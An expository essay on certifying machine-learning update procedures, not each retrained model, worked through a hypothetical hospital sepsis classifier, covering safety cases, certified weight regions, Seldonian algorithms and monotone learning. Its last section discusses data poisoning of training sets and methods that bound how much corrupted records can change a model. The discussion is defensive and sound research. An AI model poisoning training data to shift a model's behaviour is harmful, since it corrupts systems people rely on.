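# Assuring the learning procedure instead of each model it produces

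## What it means to assure a learning procedure

A machine-learning model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights, which are numbers set by a training algorithm. Developers choose the model's structure and an objective, and the algorithm adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a body of example data. Conventional software starts from a specification, so a reviewer can trace a piece of code back to the requirement it meets, which isn't possible with a trained model's weights. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover a modern AI system's capabilities after training it.

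Developers usually train a model once, check it on data held back from training, and save it with its weights fixed, but conditions change. In *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (2023), Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues on a US Navy team trained a small image classifier on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It classified digits rotated by 10 to 20 degrees perfectly but got only 22% right at 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining on newer data can repair that kind of failure, but it can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses an old skill while learning a new one.

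An *update* is one run of such retraining. It uses new data to turn the current model into a *candidate model*, which nobody should use until it passes its *acceptance tests*, checks that the developers fixed in advance. The update algorithm, the rules on its data and the acceptance tests together make up the *learning procedure*. Goodman and colleagues built a small learning procedure that replaced the old weights only if they failed the safety and performance standards and the new ones met them. An optional setting also let new weights that met the standards replace old ones that met them but performed worse. A human supervisor had to approve each replacement, unless operators switched this requirement off. In their trials on digit images, retraining kept accuracy up when the rotation drifted slowly and made no significant difference when it changed fast.

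### Why assessing every model is hard

For example, a hospital might use a classifier that reads patients' records and flags those likely to have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis that it flags. At 90% sensitivity, it flags 90 of every 100 patients with sepsis and misses the other 10. If the supplier retrains it every month for two years, it produces 24 new models.

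Suppose the hospital wants to show each month, with 95% confidence, that the classifier misses fewer than 10% of sepsis patients. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, reports that if a test finds no failures, 29 independent trials are enough to put the failure rate below 10% at that confidence, while getting below 1% takes 299 trials and below 0.1% takes 2,995. So the hospital needs 29 confirmed sepsis patients in a row with no misses. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 95%, well above the required 90%, would pass only about 23% of the time (0.95^29). To pass reliably, the supplier would have to build a much better classifier, or the hospital would have to find many more patients for each of the 24 monthly tests.

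Other fields update faster. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military systems, observes that re-certifying from scratch after every patch cannot keep pace with weekly updates. Sometimes the owner does not know about an update. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing AI in companies, warns that a system that passes today may fail tomorrow because the provider quietly changed the underlying model. Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022) note in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* that if a system keeps learning while it works, there does not seem to be a stable model to test.

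One approach is to certify the learning procedure once, thoroughly, and argue that each model it produces inherits the assurance. Assurance here means justifiable confidence, and *inherited assurance* is confidence in a model based on evidence about the procedure that produced it. The idea has precedents outside machine learning. A verified compiler comes with a proof that covers every program it translates. A manufacturer that has validated its sterilization process doesn't have to open each sterile pack to test it. Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the US Food and Drug Administration lets a device maker make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission.

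### Safety cases, process evidence and product evidence

Safety engineers already have a form for presenting this kind of argument so that others can check it. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and cites the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which ties the claim of safety to a given application and operating environment. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is something like a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In an insulin pump example from *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), the top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. It breaks down into claims about low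 blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, and each of those breaks down further until evidence can support the resulting claims directly.

*Process evidence* concerns how a thing was made. For a trained model, according to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), it covers the choice of model type, how the developers derived the parameters, and how they carried out the process. *Product evidence* comes from examining the thing itself, for instance by running the sepsis classifier on patients whose diagnosis is already known.

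Process evidence became important in safety engineering largely because testing a product cannot demonstrate the lowest failure rates. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, report that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates of about one in a thousand to one in ten thousand per hour, while the most critical civil aviation software corresponds to one in a billion per flying hour. They cite an estimate that testing to that level would take 114,155 years. Standards bodies therefore ask for evidence of a rigorous process. Habli and colleagues object that this leaves an "inductive gap", because good tools and methods need not yield the required failure rate, and somebody has to argue explicitly from the process to the behaviour of the finished software.

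Feakins and colleagues, in contrast, criticise safety cases for advanced AI that rest mainly on tests at deployment. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that a good record in test flights would not be enough by itself. The two criticisms are compatible, since both reject safety cases that rely on only one kind of evidence.

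In *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (2023), Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues propose a certification scheme that covers the training data, the training process and the resulting model, each with its own stated property and evidence. Their example is a malware detector that should withstand attackers who disguise their software. The data check passed because it found no planted samples in the training set. The process check failed because the developers had used neither of the two hardening techniques that the scheme required. The model check also failed, because the detector had to catch more than 95% of disguised malware and caught none. A certificate for the data alone would have been accurate but of no use to the buyer. The process check explained the failure, but one example chosen by the scheme's designers cannot show how often process checks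 predict what a model will do. Anisetti and colleagues add that certificates must follow a model as it changes, but leave the mechanism for later work.

### The argument in numbered premises

Written out for one monthly update of the sepsis classifier, the case for inherited assurance runs as follows.

1. The algorithm has a stated property. For example, given data of the right kind, it produces a model with at least 90% sensitivity, or it never moves the model far from the last approved version.
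2. The data met stated conditions. The month's records came from the intended patients, with correct diagnoses, and nobody tampered with them.
3. The approved procedure is the one that ran. The supplier used the certified code and settings, and skipped no step.
4. The acceptance tests catch what remains. If premises 1 to 3 still allow a bad candidate, the tests stop it.
5. The conditions of use have not changed. The hospital uses the classifier on the same kinds of patients, for the same decisions, as when it approved the procedure.
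6. So the new model is acceptable.

The first three premises only work together. A guarantee about an algorithm is that the result will have the property if the data and the way the algorithm runs meet certain conditions. Even a proven guarantee doesn't cover this month's model if the laboratory mislabelled a tenth of the diagnoses or an engineer changed a setting.

Premise 4 brings in product evidence, so models that inherit assurance are still tested before release, but the first three premises justify a lighter test. In a hypothetical example, a weak acceptance test passes 95% of acceptable candidates and 20% of unacceptable ones. If 98% of the procedure's candidates are acceptable, only about 0.4% of the models that pass will be unacceptable, compared with about 12% if 60% of the candidates are acceptable. This calculation assumes that the test can detect the flaws the procedure leaves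 behind. If elderly patients are missing from both the training and test records, the test will pass nearly every model that fails on elderly patients, so it adds almost no evidence that a model works for them.

Premise 5 lies outside the supplier's control. Bakirtzis and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that must land wherever it loses its wireless connection, in an area where a delivery robot moves on the ground. Buildings weaken the signal, so the same drone is more likely to land on the robot in a city than in a suburb. They propose certifying pairs of use and context, and revising the permitted pairs as testing and deployment provide evidence.

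For systems that keep learning, the premise that conditions have not changed also conflicts with the usual reason for retraining, which is that patients, equipment or treatment have changed. The argument holds only if the certificate specifies a range of conditions wide enough to make retraining worthwhile but narrow enough for the evidence behind the other premises to cover it.

### How strong the inheritance is

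"Every model inherits the assurance" can mean at least three things, which differ a good deal over 24 updates. Here, *s* is a model's sensitivity and δ (delta) is a small probability of failure.

| Guarantee | What it claims for the sepsis classifier |
|---|---|
| Universal | *s* ≥ 90% for every model the procedure can produce |
| High-probability | For each update, the chance that *s* ≥ 90% is at least 1 − δ |
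| Average | The expected value of *s* is at least 90% |

An *invariant* is a property that holds universally. It is the only guarantee that covers any number of updates without extra work, but it is hard to get. *General Machine Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper on learning under changing conditions, notes that for realistic, expressive families of models an exact check may be computationally hard or even undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could settle every case. According to the paper, practical certificates will probably rely on conservative approximations or high-confidence statistics.

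Under the high-probability guarantee, the risk of at least one failure grows with each update. If δ is 5% and the updates succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 24 models meet the 90% mark is 0.95 to the power 24, or about 29%, so the hospital will more likely than not run a classifier that falls short at some point in the two years. Independence is doubtful, because each update starts from the previous model. Without it, the supplier can safely bound the total risk by adding up the separate risks, and being 95% sure of all 24 models then requires a δ of about 0.2% per update. The probability also describes the procedure before the month's data arrive, and it may no longer hold for the model now flagging patients once more is known about that model.

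A guarantee that holds only on average allows individual models to do much worse. If 23 models have 91% sensitivity and one has 67%, the average is exactly 90%, but the hospital misses a third of its sepsis patients during the month it uses the worst model. An average miss rate of 10% by itself allows up to half of all models to miss 20% or more of cases. This may be tolerable for a researcher comparing algorithms, but less so for a hospital, which uses one model at a time.

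### The view that every change is a new claim

Several recent authors doubt that assurance passes from one model to the next. Srivastava wrote in November 2026 that "every intervention is a new claim." On this view, anyone who restricts an AI agent's permissions, adds human review or refreshes the data is making a new claim about how the system behaves, and that claim needs its own evidence, limits and decision. Monthly retraining of the sepsis classifier is a data refresh, so the same requirement would apply to each retraining.

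Other papers reach similar conclusions. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that learn to predict their surroundings, argues that successful adaptation is not evidence that a system is still safe after an update. It also finds little direct evidence for re-certifying such systems automatically. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) considers what an agent may do after it has learned something. If the learning affects that question, the paper proposes that the agent's authority be reassessed using evidence gathered after the change, rather than carried over because the agent is nominally the same. The old evaluation may still be correct, but only about the agent as it was before the change.

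Srivastava's rules are milder than the slogan. Each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on and how critical each one is, and a change to a component affects the evidence in proportion. If evidence depends critically on the model, someone reviews it after a patch, someone reruns the test after a minor update, and the evidence no longer counts after a major change. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, likewise want developers to re-establish only the evidence affected by a replaced component. Neither proposal has been tested much yet. Srivastava says that nobody has validated the method empirically, and its worked example, a refund agent, is invented.

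Rules like these narrow the disagreement. A proof about the update algorithm depends on the algorithm and on assumptions about the data, not on any particular weights, so it still holds after a monthly retraining that meets those assumptions. A measurement of last month's sensitivity depends on last month's weights, so after retraining it lapses or needs repeating. Someone who believes in inherited assurance can accept all of this. The remaining dispute is over how far the evidence that stays valid after an update can support the claim that matters to the hospital, 90% sensitivity on its own patients.

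Small changes also add up. If the supplier classes each retraining as a patch, a reviewer could confirm the original evidence 24 times while the classifier drifts far from the one the hospital first approved. Srivastava acknowledges that the method does not model this drift and leaves each organisation to set its own limit on cumulative change.

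## Guarantees proved about the update algorithm

A supplier can rule out this kind of cumulative drift by limiting in advance how far retraining may move the classifier's weights. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) find a region around the current weights in which every possible model provably meets a stated requirement. They then force each update to end inside that region, so every updated model is guaranteed to meet the requirement. Other researchers have proved high-probability guarantees for what they call Seldonian algorithms, and average guarantees for monotone learning, the study of learners that do not get worse as their data accumulate. The proofs differ in how much new evidence each update needs, and in how much of the guarantee still holds when the patients change.

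### A region in which every model is safe

Let θ (theta) stand for the model's current weights, and M(θ, D′) for the change that an update makes to them after training on new data D′. A score φ (phi) grades the model on one case x whose correct answer is y. For the sepsis classifier, φ is 1 if the model misses a patient with sepsis and 0 if it flags the patient. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call an update mechanism safe if

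E[φ(θ + M(θ, D′), x, y)] ≤ τ for every data set D′,

where E is the average over the population, here all patients with sepsis, and τ (tau) is a threshold. Setting τ to 10% gives the hospital's requirement of 90% sensitivity. Because the condition covers every data set, it covers mislabelled data and data that an attacker has chosen. It does not require the model to do well on the new data, since nobody could guarantee that for arbitrary data. An update that leaves the weights alone is therefore safe whenever the current model is, and the difficulty lies in finding a mechanism that is safe and still learns something.

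Their solution gives each weight a lower and an upper limit, so the allowed models fill a box with one dimension per weight. Suppose a toy classifier adds 2 times a heart-rate score to 1 times a temperature score and flags any patient whose total exceeds 2. In the box, the first weight ranges from 1.8 to 2.2 and the second from 0.7 to 1.3. A patient with scores of 1.0 and 0.5 gets a total of 2.5 from the current model and at least 2.15 from any model in the box, so all of them flag this patient. A patient with scores of 0.8 and 0.6 gets 2.2 from the current model but could get as little as 1.86 from another model in the box, so the calculation counts this patient as missed. In that sample, no model in the box can miss a larger share of patients than the calculation counts as missed.

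For a neural network, interval bound propagation does the same calculation layer by layer, keeping a lower and an upper bound on each intermediate number. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the model normally. A search procedure widens the box to leave more room for learning, and narrows it when the worst-case miss rate exceeds the threshold. Retraining can then use any algorithm and any data. If retraining proposes 2.5 for the toy classifier's first weight, the update sets the weight to 2.2.

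Each updated model inherits the required property because the requirement holds at every point in the box and no update can leave the box. In the numbered argument for inherited assurance, premise 2, that the data met stated conditions, is no longer needed for this one property. Premise 3, that the approved procedure is the one that ran, reduces to checking that each weight in the new file is within its stored limits, which the hospital could repeat itself without involving patients.

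The supplier uses patient data only once, when certifying the box. Because the sample is finite, the true miss rate could be higher than the rate in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average can stray from the true average, gives a safety margin. For N patients and a 5% chance of error, the worst-case miss rate in the sample must not exceed 10% − √(ln 20 / 2N). With 1,000 sepsis patients, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, which allows 61 worst-case misses. With fewer than 150 patients, the margin is larger than 10 points, so no box can pass, even one that contains only the current model.

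The same sample covers every model in the box, so the 5% risk stays the same over 24 monthly updates, whereas it would grow with a separate test each month. But if the sample happens to be unrepresentative, all 24 models may fall short, and the method includes no later check to detect this.

The proof also requires that the supplier chose the box without looking at the certification sample. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call for records held out from training, but their pseudocode passes one data set to both the training step and the step that computes the region, so an assessor should find out how the actual code divides it. Choosing among several boxes also widens the margin. In their language-model experiments, the search ran for 700 rounds and saved a box every 20 rounds, for a total of 35. A supplier who wants 95% confidence that all 35 certificates hold must split the 5% chance of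 error among them, which raises the margin for 1,000 patients from 3.9 to 5.7 points.

The requirement can be any score with fixed upper and lower limits, averaged over a population that the supplier can sample. Accuracy qualifies, and so does the rate at which a chatbot gives forbidden answers, if someone can score the answers. An average can hide poor results for a subgroup, so to protect elderly patients, for example, the supplier has to certify a separate requirement on a sample of elderly patients. Each additional requirement makes the box smaller.

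In the experiments, the guarantee greatly limited the model's ability to learn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a small network to recognise one pair of handwritten digits, computed a box, and then trained the network on a second pair while keeping its weights inside the box. It reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair. When they froze the 5% of weights that mattered most to the first pair and let the box spread over the others, accuracy rose to 39%. It reached 73% when they used a small advance sample of the second pair to decide which weights to leave free, although results varied considerably between runs. A supplier in the same position would want records resembling next month's patients before computing the box.

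After each task in a series, the method computes a box of allowed weights and keeps only its overlap with the earlier boxes, so the room for change shrinks, and the procedure stops if no overlap remains. If the supplier stores old records, it can instead compute a new box around the latest weights. In the hardest of three settings, the method with 15,000 stored records beat an established technique that also reuses old data. In one setting on colour photographs, its models were more accurate than those of rival methods, but their certified minimum accuracy was lower than the accuracy the rivals reached without a certificate. Worst-case bounds are commonly lower than actual performance, so a regulator who counts only the certified figure would underestimate the accuracy of the model the hospital gets.

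### A safety test inside the algorithm

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), start from the position of the person who uses a learning algorithm. This person can usually recognise bad behaviour but has no idea which weights cause it. They therefore ask the algorithm's designer to guarantee that

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm, and a(D) is the model it returns. The user chooses g, a measure that is above zero when the model's behaviour is unacceptable, and δ, the tolerated chance of getting a model that behaves unacceptably. For the sepsis classifier, g is the miss rate minus 10%. Algorithms with this guarantee are called Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction.

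Only the data is random in the formula. If someone drew many complete data sets from the same source and trained a model on each, at most a fraction δ of the models should behave badly. If δ is 5%, the resulting 95% confidence applies to the training procedure rather than to any one model.

Suppose the supplier updates the sepsis classifier using records collected over a month from 600 confirmed sepsis patients and many patients without sepsis. The algorithm splits the records into two halves, D₁ and D₂, with 300 sepsis patients in each. In candidate selection, it uses D₁ to find one candidate model that raises few false alarms and looks likely to pass the safety test. The safety test runs this candidate on D₂ and computes an upper confidence bound on its miss rate. If the bound is at most 10%, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the hospital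 keeps its current classifier.

The choice of bound strongly affects which candidates pass. With 300 patients, Hoeffding's inequality adds 7.1 points to the observed miss rate, so a candidate may miss at most 8 of them. An exact binomial calculation, which is valid here because each patient is either flagged or missed, allows 21 misses. A candidate with a true sensitivity of 95% would pass the exact test about 95% of the time and the Hoeffding test less than 4% of the time. One with a true sensitivity of 88% would pass the exact test about 0.3% of the time. Many measures of bad behaviour have no exact calculation, so the designer has to choose between a bound that needs a lot of data and an approximate one, such as one based on Student's t-test. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on approximations quasi-Seldonian, and ask designers to state which assumptions might be false.

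The answer "No Solution Found" counts as a success in the formula. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier paper on the framework, points out that an algorithm that always gives this answer is therefore Seldonian.

The 95% guarantee therefore applies to runs of the algorithm, including those that return nothing. If a supplier's training method produced only candidates with a sensitivity of 89.9%, fewer than one run in 20 would return a model, but every model returned would fail the requirement. Keeping the current classifier may not be safe either, because the framework does not assume that it meets the requirement.

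Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard learning methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. Two versions of the Seldonian algorithm kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a guarantee that holds with approximately 95% probability. In a second task, predicting whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, they imposed five definitions of fairness, one at a time. The Seldonian classifiers reliably satisfied all five, while two existing fairness methods each violated at least one.

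Thomas and colleagues also tested a Seldonian algorithm that adjusted insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. Across 200 trials it never changed the treatment in a way that made low blood sugar more common, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often did make low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues present their demonstrations, which used one data set and one simulator, as proof of principle.

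The proof first fixes D₁, which also fixes the candidate. If that candidate is unsafe, the test on D₂ accepts it with probability at most δ. This bound holds for any D₁ and any way of picking the candidate, so it also holds overall. A program that picked weights at random would therefore have the same 95% guarantee, though it would almost never return a model.

Certifying this algorithm differs from testing each model partly in where the test is run. A supplier who trained the classifier in the ordinary way, then ran the same test on 300 untouched sepsis patients before release, could claim the same probability. Putting the test inside the algorithm lets an assessor inspect the code once and confirm that no model is released without passing. It also means candidate selection wastes fewer months on models that were bound to fail. But it doesn't reduce the number of patients needed, since each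 of the 24 updates needs its own held-out records. For the one requirement it covers, the certified algorithm does replace monthly testing with a property of the procedure.

Later work has extended the approach to variance, for users who care how much results vary as well as their average. The University of Massachusetts group's news page, *AI Safety Research*, lists a 2021 paper on high-confidence estimates of variance. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also turns a user's stated risk tolerance into a constraint, but it objects that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that somebody else has already trained. That is right if regulating means adjusting the model, though the safety test alone could still accept or reject it.

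### Learning that does not get worse with more data

Monotone learning sets a more modest goal. Let S_n be a training set of n cases, A(S_n) the model that algorithm A learns from it, and R the model's true error. A is monotone if, for every n,

E[R(A(S_{n+1}))] ≤ E[R(A(S_n))].

The average E runs over all the training sets the supplier might have drawn, so one more case must not make the model worse on average. Some of the most common learning methods don't meet this requirement, though most people take it for granted.

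Loog, Viering and Mey (2019), in *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, study very small examples, including one in which a learner fits the line y = h·x by least squares. Nearly every case has x = 0.1 and y = 1, but one in 100,000 has x = 1 and y = 1. A learner trained only on common cases sets h to 10, which fits them exactly but predicts 10 instead of 1 for the rare case. If a sample of 99 includes one rare case, h drops to about 5.5, and the prediction for every common case drops from 1 to about 0.55. Larger samples are more likely to include a rare case, and at 99 there are still too few common cases to outweigh it. The expected squared error works out to about 0.00082 with one training case and about 0.00101 with 99, an increase of 24%, before it falls again with larger samples.

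Loog and colleagues prove that, for linear models trained with any of three standard measures of error, at any sample size, however large, there is some population for which one more case raises the expected error. Regularisation, a common remedy that discourages extreme weights, made the problem worse in one of their examples. *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning* (2020) draws attention to error curves that keep oscillating however large the sample grows. All of this is consistent with the usual theory, which gives an upper bound on the error that falls as the sample grows but allows the error itself to rise and fall below that bound.

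*Making Learners (More) Monotone* (Viering, Mey and Loog, 2019) presents an algorithm that uses held-out data to keep a learner from getting worse as it receives more data. In each round, the algorithm splits a new batch of data in two. It trains a new model on one part together with all earlier data, then compares the new model with the best earlier one on the other part. The new model replaces the earlier one only if a statistical test finds it significantly better. If the test has a false-alarm rate of α, the probability that the model in use never gets worse over n rounds is at least (1 − α)^n. This guarantee applies to a single sequence of models, which makes it stronger in practice than a guarantee about the average, but the bound falls with every round.

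The experiments consist of 100 simulations on each of three data sets, with α at 5%. Two of the data sets are artificial and built so that a learner can get worse with more data. In "peaking", the error spikes when the number of cases is close to the number of input features, and in "dipping", the learner does best with a limited amount of data. The third is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Data set | Updates that made the model worse, standard learner | The same, with the test | Average error, standard learner | The same, with the test |
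|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peaking | 31% | 0% | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| Dipping | 50% | 0% | 49% | 38% |
| MNIST | 27% | under 1% | 42% | 41% |

The test removed nearly all the harmful updates, with almost no increase in average error. But with small validation sets and a low α, the test could no longer detect real improvements, so the algorithm got stuck on an old model.

For the hospital, the larger weakness is the choice of error measure. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. The current classifier misses 5 of them and raises 100 false alarms, for 105 errors. A candidate misses 15 and raises 60 false alarms, for 75 errors. The candidate makes fewer errors in total, but its sensitivity is 70%, down from 90%. The supplier would have to compare the models on missed sepsis cases instead, and even then, a guarantee of "no worse than before" would not ensure at least 90% sensitivity if the first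 model fell short of it.

As data accumulate, a classification algorithm can approach the best possible error without its expected error ever rising, whatever the population. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi asked in 1996 whether such an algorithm exists, and Pestov constructed one in *A universally consistent learning rule with a universally monotone error* (2022). *Monotone Learning* (Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, 2022) proves that any classification algorithm can be converted into one whose expected error never rises.

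Bousquet and colleagues' construction runs the original algorithm on longer and longer initial portions of the data and uses held-out cases to decide whether to switch to the newer model. A held-out comparison sometimes picks the worse model by chance, and that small risk is enough to raise the average error. To compensate, the construction adds random noise to the model's answers and reduces it as the data grow, so that the guaranteed gain from less noise offsets the occasional wrong switch. Noise harms only a classifier that does better than guessing, so the algorithm first checks whether relabelling all the answers would improve them.

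The guarantee may come with a higher error, up to that of the original algorithm trained on about one-thirtieth of the data, plus a term proportional to √(log m / m), where m is the number of cases. With 10,000 records, the error could match that of a model trained on about 330, plus roughly 3 percentage points multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify. A hospital would also have to accept a classifier that deliberately randomises some of its answers.

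### When the patients change

All of these proofs assume that the cases used as evidence are drawn independently from the same population as the cases that matter. For the certified box, that population is the one the supplier sampled for certification. The certificate remains valid however the training data change, but it does not cover new kinds of patient. In the Navy team's experiment with rotated digits, a certificate for digits turned by up to 10 degrees would have remained true while the classifier failed on digits turned by 90. The box might even have prevented the repair by keeping the weights close to those of the failing model.

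A certificate can still guarantee that the classifier meets the hospital's limit after a small change in patients, if its bound is below that limit. Suppose the certificate caps the miss rate at 6%, and a new ward then brings in sepsis patients unlike any in the sample, while the others stay as they were. In the worst case, the classifier misses all the new patients. If they make up 4% of sepsis patients, the overall miss rate is at most 9.8%, which is within the limit. If they make up 5%, it could reach 10.7%, which is over the limit. The same arithmetic applies to the bound from a Seldonian safety test.

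That test copes better with slow change because it uses recent records each month. Only D₂ has to resemble the patients on whom the hospital will use the model, and the training half can come from anywhere. But confirmed diagnoses take time to arrive, so the test data always come from a slightly earlier population, and an abrupt change can make a passing result worthless within days. After such a change, the supplier may also have too few new records to certify any candidate. The algorithm then returns "No Solution Found" and leaves the existing classifier in place, even though the change has made it perform worse. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* acknowledges that the approach may not suit applications that require a decision other than "No Solution Found".

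A shift in the population undermines a guarantee of monotone learning. The algorithm of Viering and colleagues would still compare two models on this month's records and usually keep the better one, but the error could rise from month to month because the population on which it is measured keeps changing. The construction of Bousquet and colleagues is more vulnerable to a shift because it trains on initial stretches of the data and ignores later cases until it has enough of them for the next stretch. If the records are in date order, it learns from the oldest patients and sets aside the newest.

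### Applying the guarantees to large language models

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues argue that their method could in principle cover models of any size, since the calculation takes only as much compute as a few ordinary runs of the model. But the bounds get looser as a network gets deeper and wider. An interval in an early layer spreads through every later one, so the search tends to leave the early weights almost no room to change, and most of the learning has to happen near the output.

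Their language-model experiments avoid the difficulty. They took embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model computes to represent a text, from models supplied by five companies, including OpenAI and Alibaba. They trained a single linear layer on these embeddings to detect hate speech in online comments, certified a box for that layer, and updated it on five other collections of text. The certificates guaranteed non-trivial accuracy on the original comments. Accuracy on the new collections sometimes fell slightly and sometimes matched or beat a baseline without a certificate. They call this the first empirical evidence that such guarantees can work in real systems built on language models. But the experiments updated only a small classifier and never changed the language model's own weights, so they leave open whether anyone could certify a useful box for retraining a chatbot. The certificate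 would also no longer hold if the supplier of the embeddings replaced its model.

Model size does not limit a Seldonian safety test, because the work involved depends on the number of test cases, not the number of weights. The test needs a measurable kind of bad behaviour and a representative sample of future use. Both are harder to get for a chatbot than for a sepsis classifier, since users change what they ask and some look for inputs that make the model fail. Detecting rare harms also requires very large samples. Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the approach on regression, classification and a simple dosing policy, all at a much smaller scale than a language model.

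The theorem of Bousquet and colleagues needs no access to the inside of the original algorithm, but it requires running that algorithm repeatedly on growing amounts of data, which is expensive when one training run takes months. It also covers only accuracy in classification tasks with a fixed set of labels. Predicting the next word is such a task, but few people would judge a chatbot by its next-word accuracy. The method of Viering and colleagues is easier to apply to large models, since it needs only the old model, the new one and a batch of fresh cases with a measure of error. At that scale it amounts to comparing two versions on held-out cases, and its strength depends on those cases.

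## Controls on the training data and the training run

A certified box of weights needs no conditions on the training data, but it covers only the properties the supplier certified. For every other property, the argument for inherited assurance depends on premise 2, that the month's data met stated conditions, and premise 3, that the approved procedure was the one that ran.

### Rules for the data

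A supplier of the sepsis classifier might apply five kinds of control to each month's records.

| Control | Example | What it should keep out |
|---|---|---|
| Source rules | Accept records only from the hospital's own system and log every transfer | Other hospitals' patients, and records that an outsider inserted |
| Labelling checks | A second clinician re-reads a random sample of diagnoses | Wrong or careless diagnoses |
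| Distribution checks | Compare ages, test results and the sepsis rate with a reference period | A changed population or a faulty instrument |
| Filters | Drop duplicates, impossible values and listed kinds of content | Known kinds of bad record |
| Size limits | Cap the month's records and each doctor's share of them | Too much influence for one month or one source |

Some of these controls are weaker than they look. Suppose that 10 of the month's 1,000 diagnoses are wrong. A second clinician who re-reads 60 records chosen at random has a better than even chance of missing all 10. If all 10 errors record sepsis in patients who don't have it, the recorded sepsis rate rises from 5% to 6%. Chance alone moves the rate by about 0.7 percentage points from month to month, so a distribution check would probably miss the change. A stricter check would catch it more often, but it would also reject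 records from the new kinds of patient that are the reason for retraining. Filters are also limited, because they remove only the problems their authors anticipated.

Limiting how many records each doctor may contribute helps bound the number of corrupt records, and a proof can use that bound, though the limit doesn't detect corruption. If each doctor may contribute at most 10 records a month, and at most one doctor's records are corrupt, then at most 10 of that month's records are corrupt.

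### A limit on the damage from corrupted records

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, object that most defences work only against known attacks, so attackers look for new ones. Their method covers every attack within a stated budget, such as any change to at most 10 records. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, turned it into a general framework with tighter ways of calculating the limits. The claim to prove is that

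P(M(D̃)) holds for every D̃ in T(D).

D is the data set that the supplier holds, and T(D) contains every data set that differs from D by no more than the budget. M is the training procedure, and P is a property of the resulting model, such as flagging a particular patient.

It is infeasible to check this by retraining on every possible data set, since there are more than 10²³ ways just to choose 10 records out of 1,000. The method instead tracks a box, which is a range of values for each weight, through a single training run. The box starts as a single point because the initial weights are known. At each step, the method calculates the lowest and highest change that the current batch could make to each weight if its 10 most damaging records were corrupt, and widens the box accordingly. The final box contains every model that any allowed corruption could have produced. This method lets training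 run as usual and computes the box along the way, whereas Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues fix their box first and keep retraining inside it.

To see how the box grows, suppose that each step averages the pushes from all 1,000 records, after capping each push between −1 and 1, and moves the weight by 0.1 times the average. Replacing one record can change its push by at most 2, so replacing ten can change the average by at most 0.02 and the weight by at most 0.002. Over 100 steps, this effect alone could move the weight by up to 0.2. The box widens further because the pushes from clean records depend on the current weights, which are uncertain by then. With 10,000 records and the same 10 corrupt, the direct effect would be a tenth as large. Without the cap, an attacker who could insert even one record could make it extreme enough to push a weight as far as they liked.

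If at most 10 records are corrupt, the model that clean data would have produced is somewhere in the box, and the supplier doesn't need to know which records they are. So if every model in the box flags a patient, the corrupt records cannot have changed that patient's result. The *certified accuracy* is the share of test cases that every model in the box gets right.

Sosnin and colleagues tested something close to a model update, using retinal scans. They trained a small network to tell normal eyes from abnormal ones, leaving out the rarest of three kinds of abnormality. They then retrained its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed the missing kind. If an attacker could change only the labels, the certified accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until the attacker could mislabel about 600 of the 3,000 new scans in each batch. If the attacker could instead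 alter the images slightly, about 500 scans were enough to lower it to that level. Beyond these points, the supplier can no longer prove that retraining was better than leaving the model alone.

The limits are often loose because the calculation assumes the worst records for each weight separately, and the records that do most harm to one weight are rarely the worst for all the others. For a model with ten weights and 128 training cases, an exact calculation cut the total width of the limits from 340 to 15, but took 54 minutes instead of about two seconds. On handwritten digits, an older method trains 3,000 models on separate slices of the data and combines their predictions by vote. It gave stronger guarantees at every level of corruption tested, but took about 20 hours, compared with a few seconds to calculate the limits. The limits were also looser for wider and deeper networks. The largest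 experiments retrained only the final layers of networks that read scans or predict a car's steering angle. These networks are far smaller than a language model.

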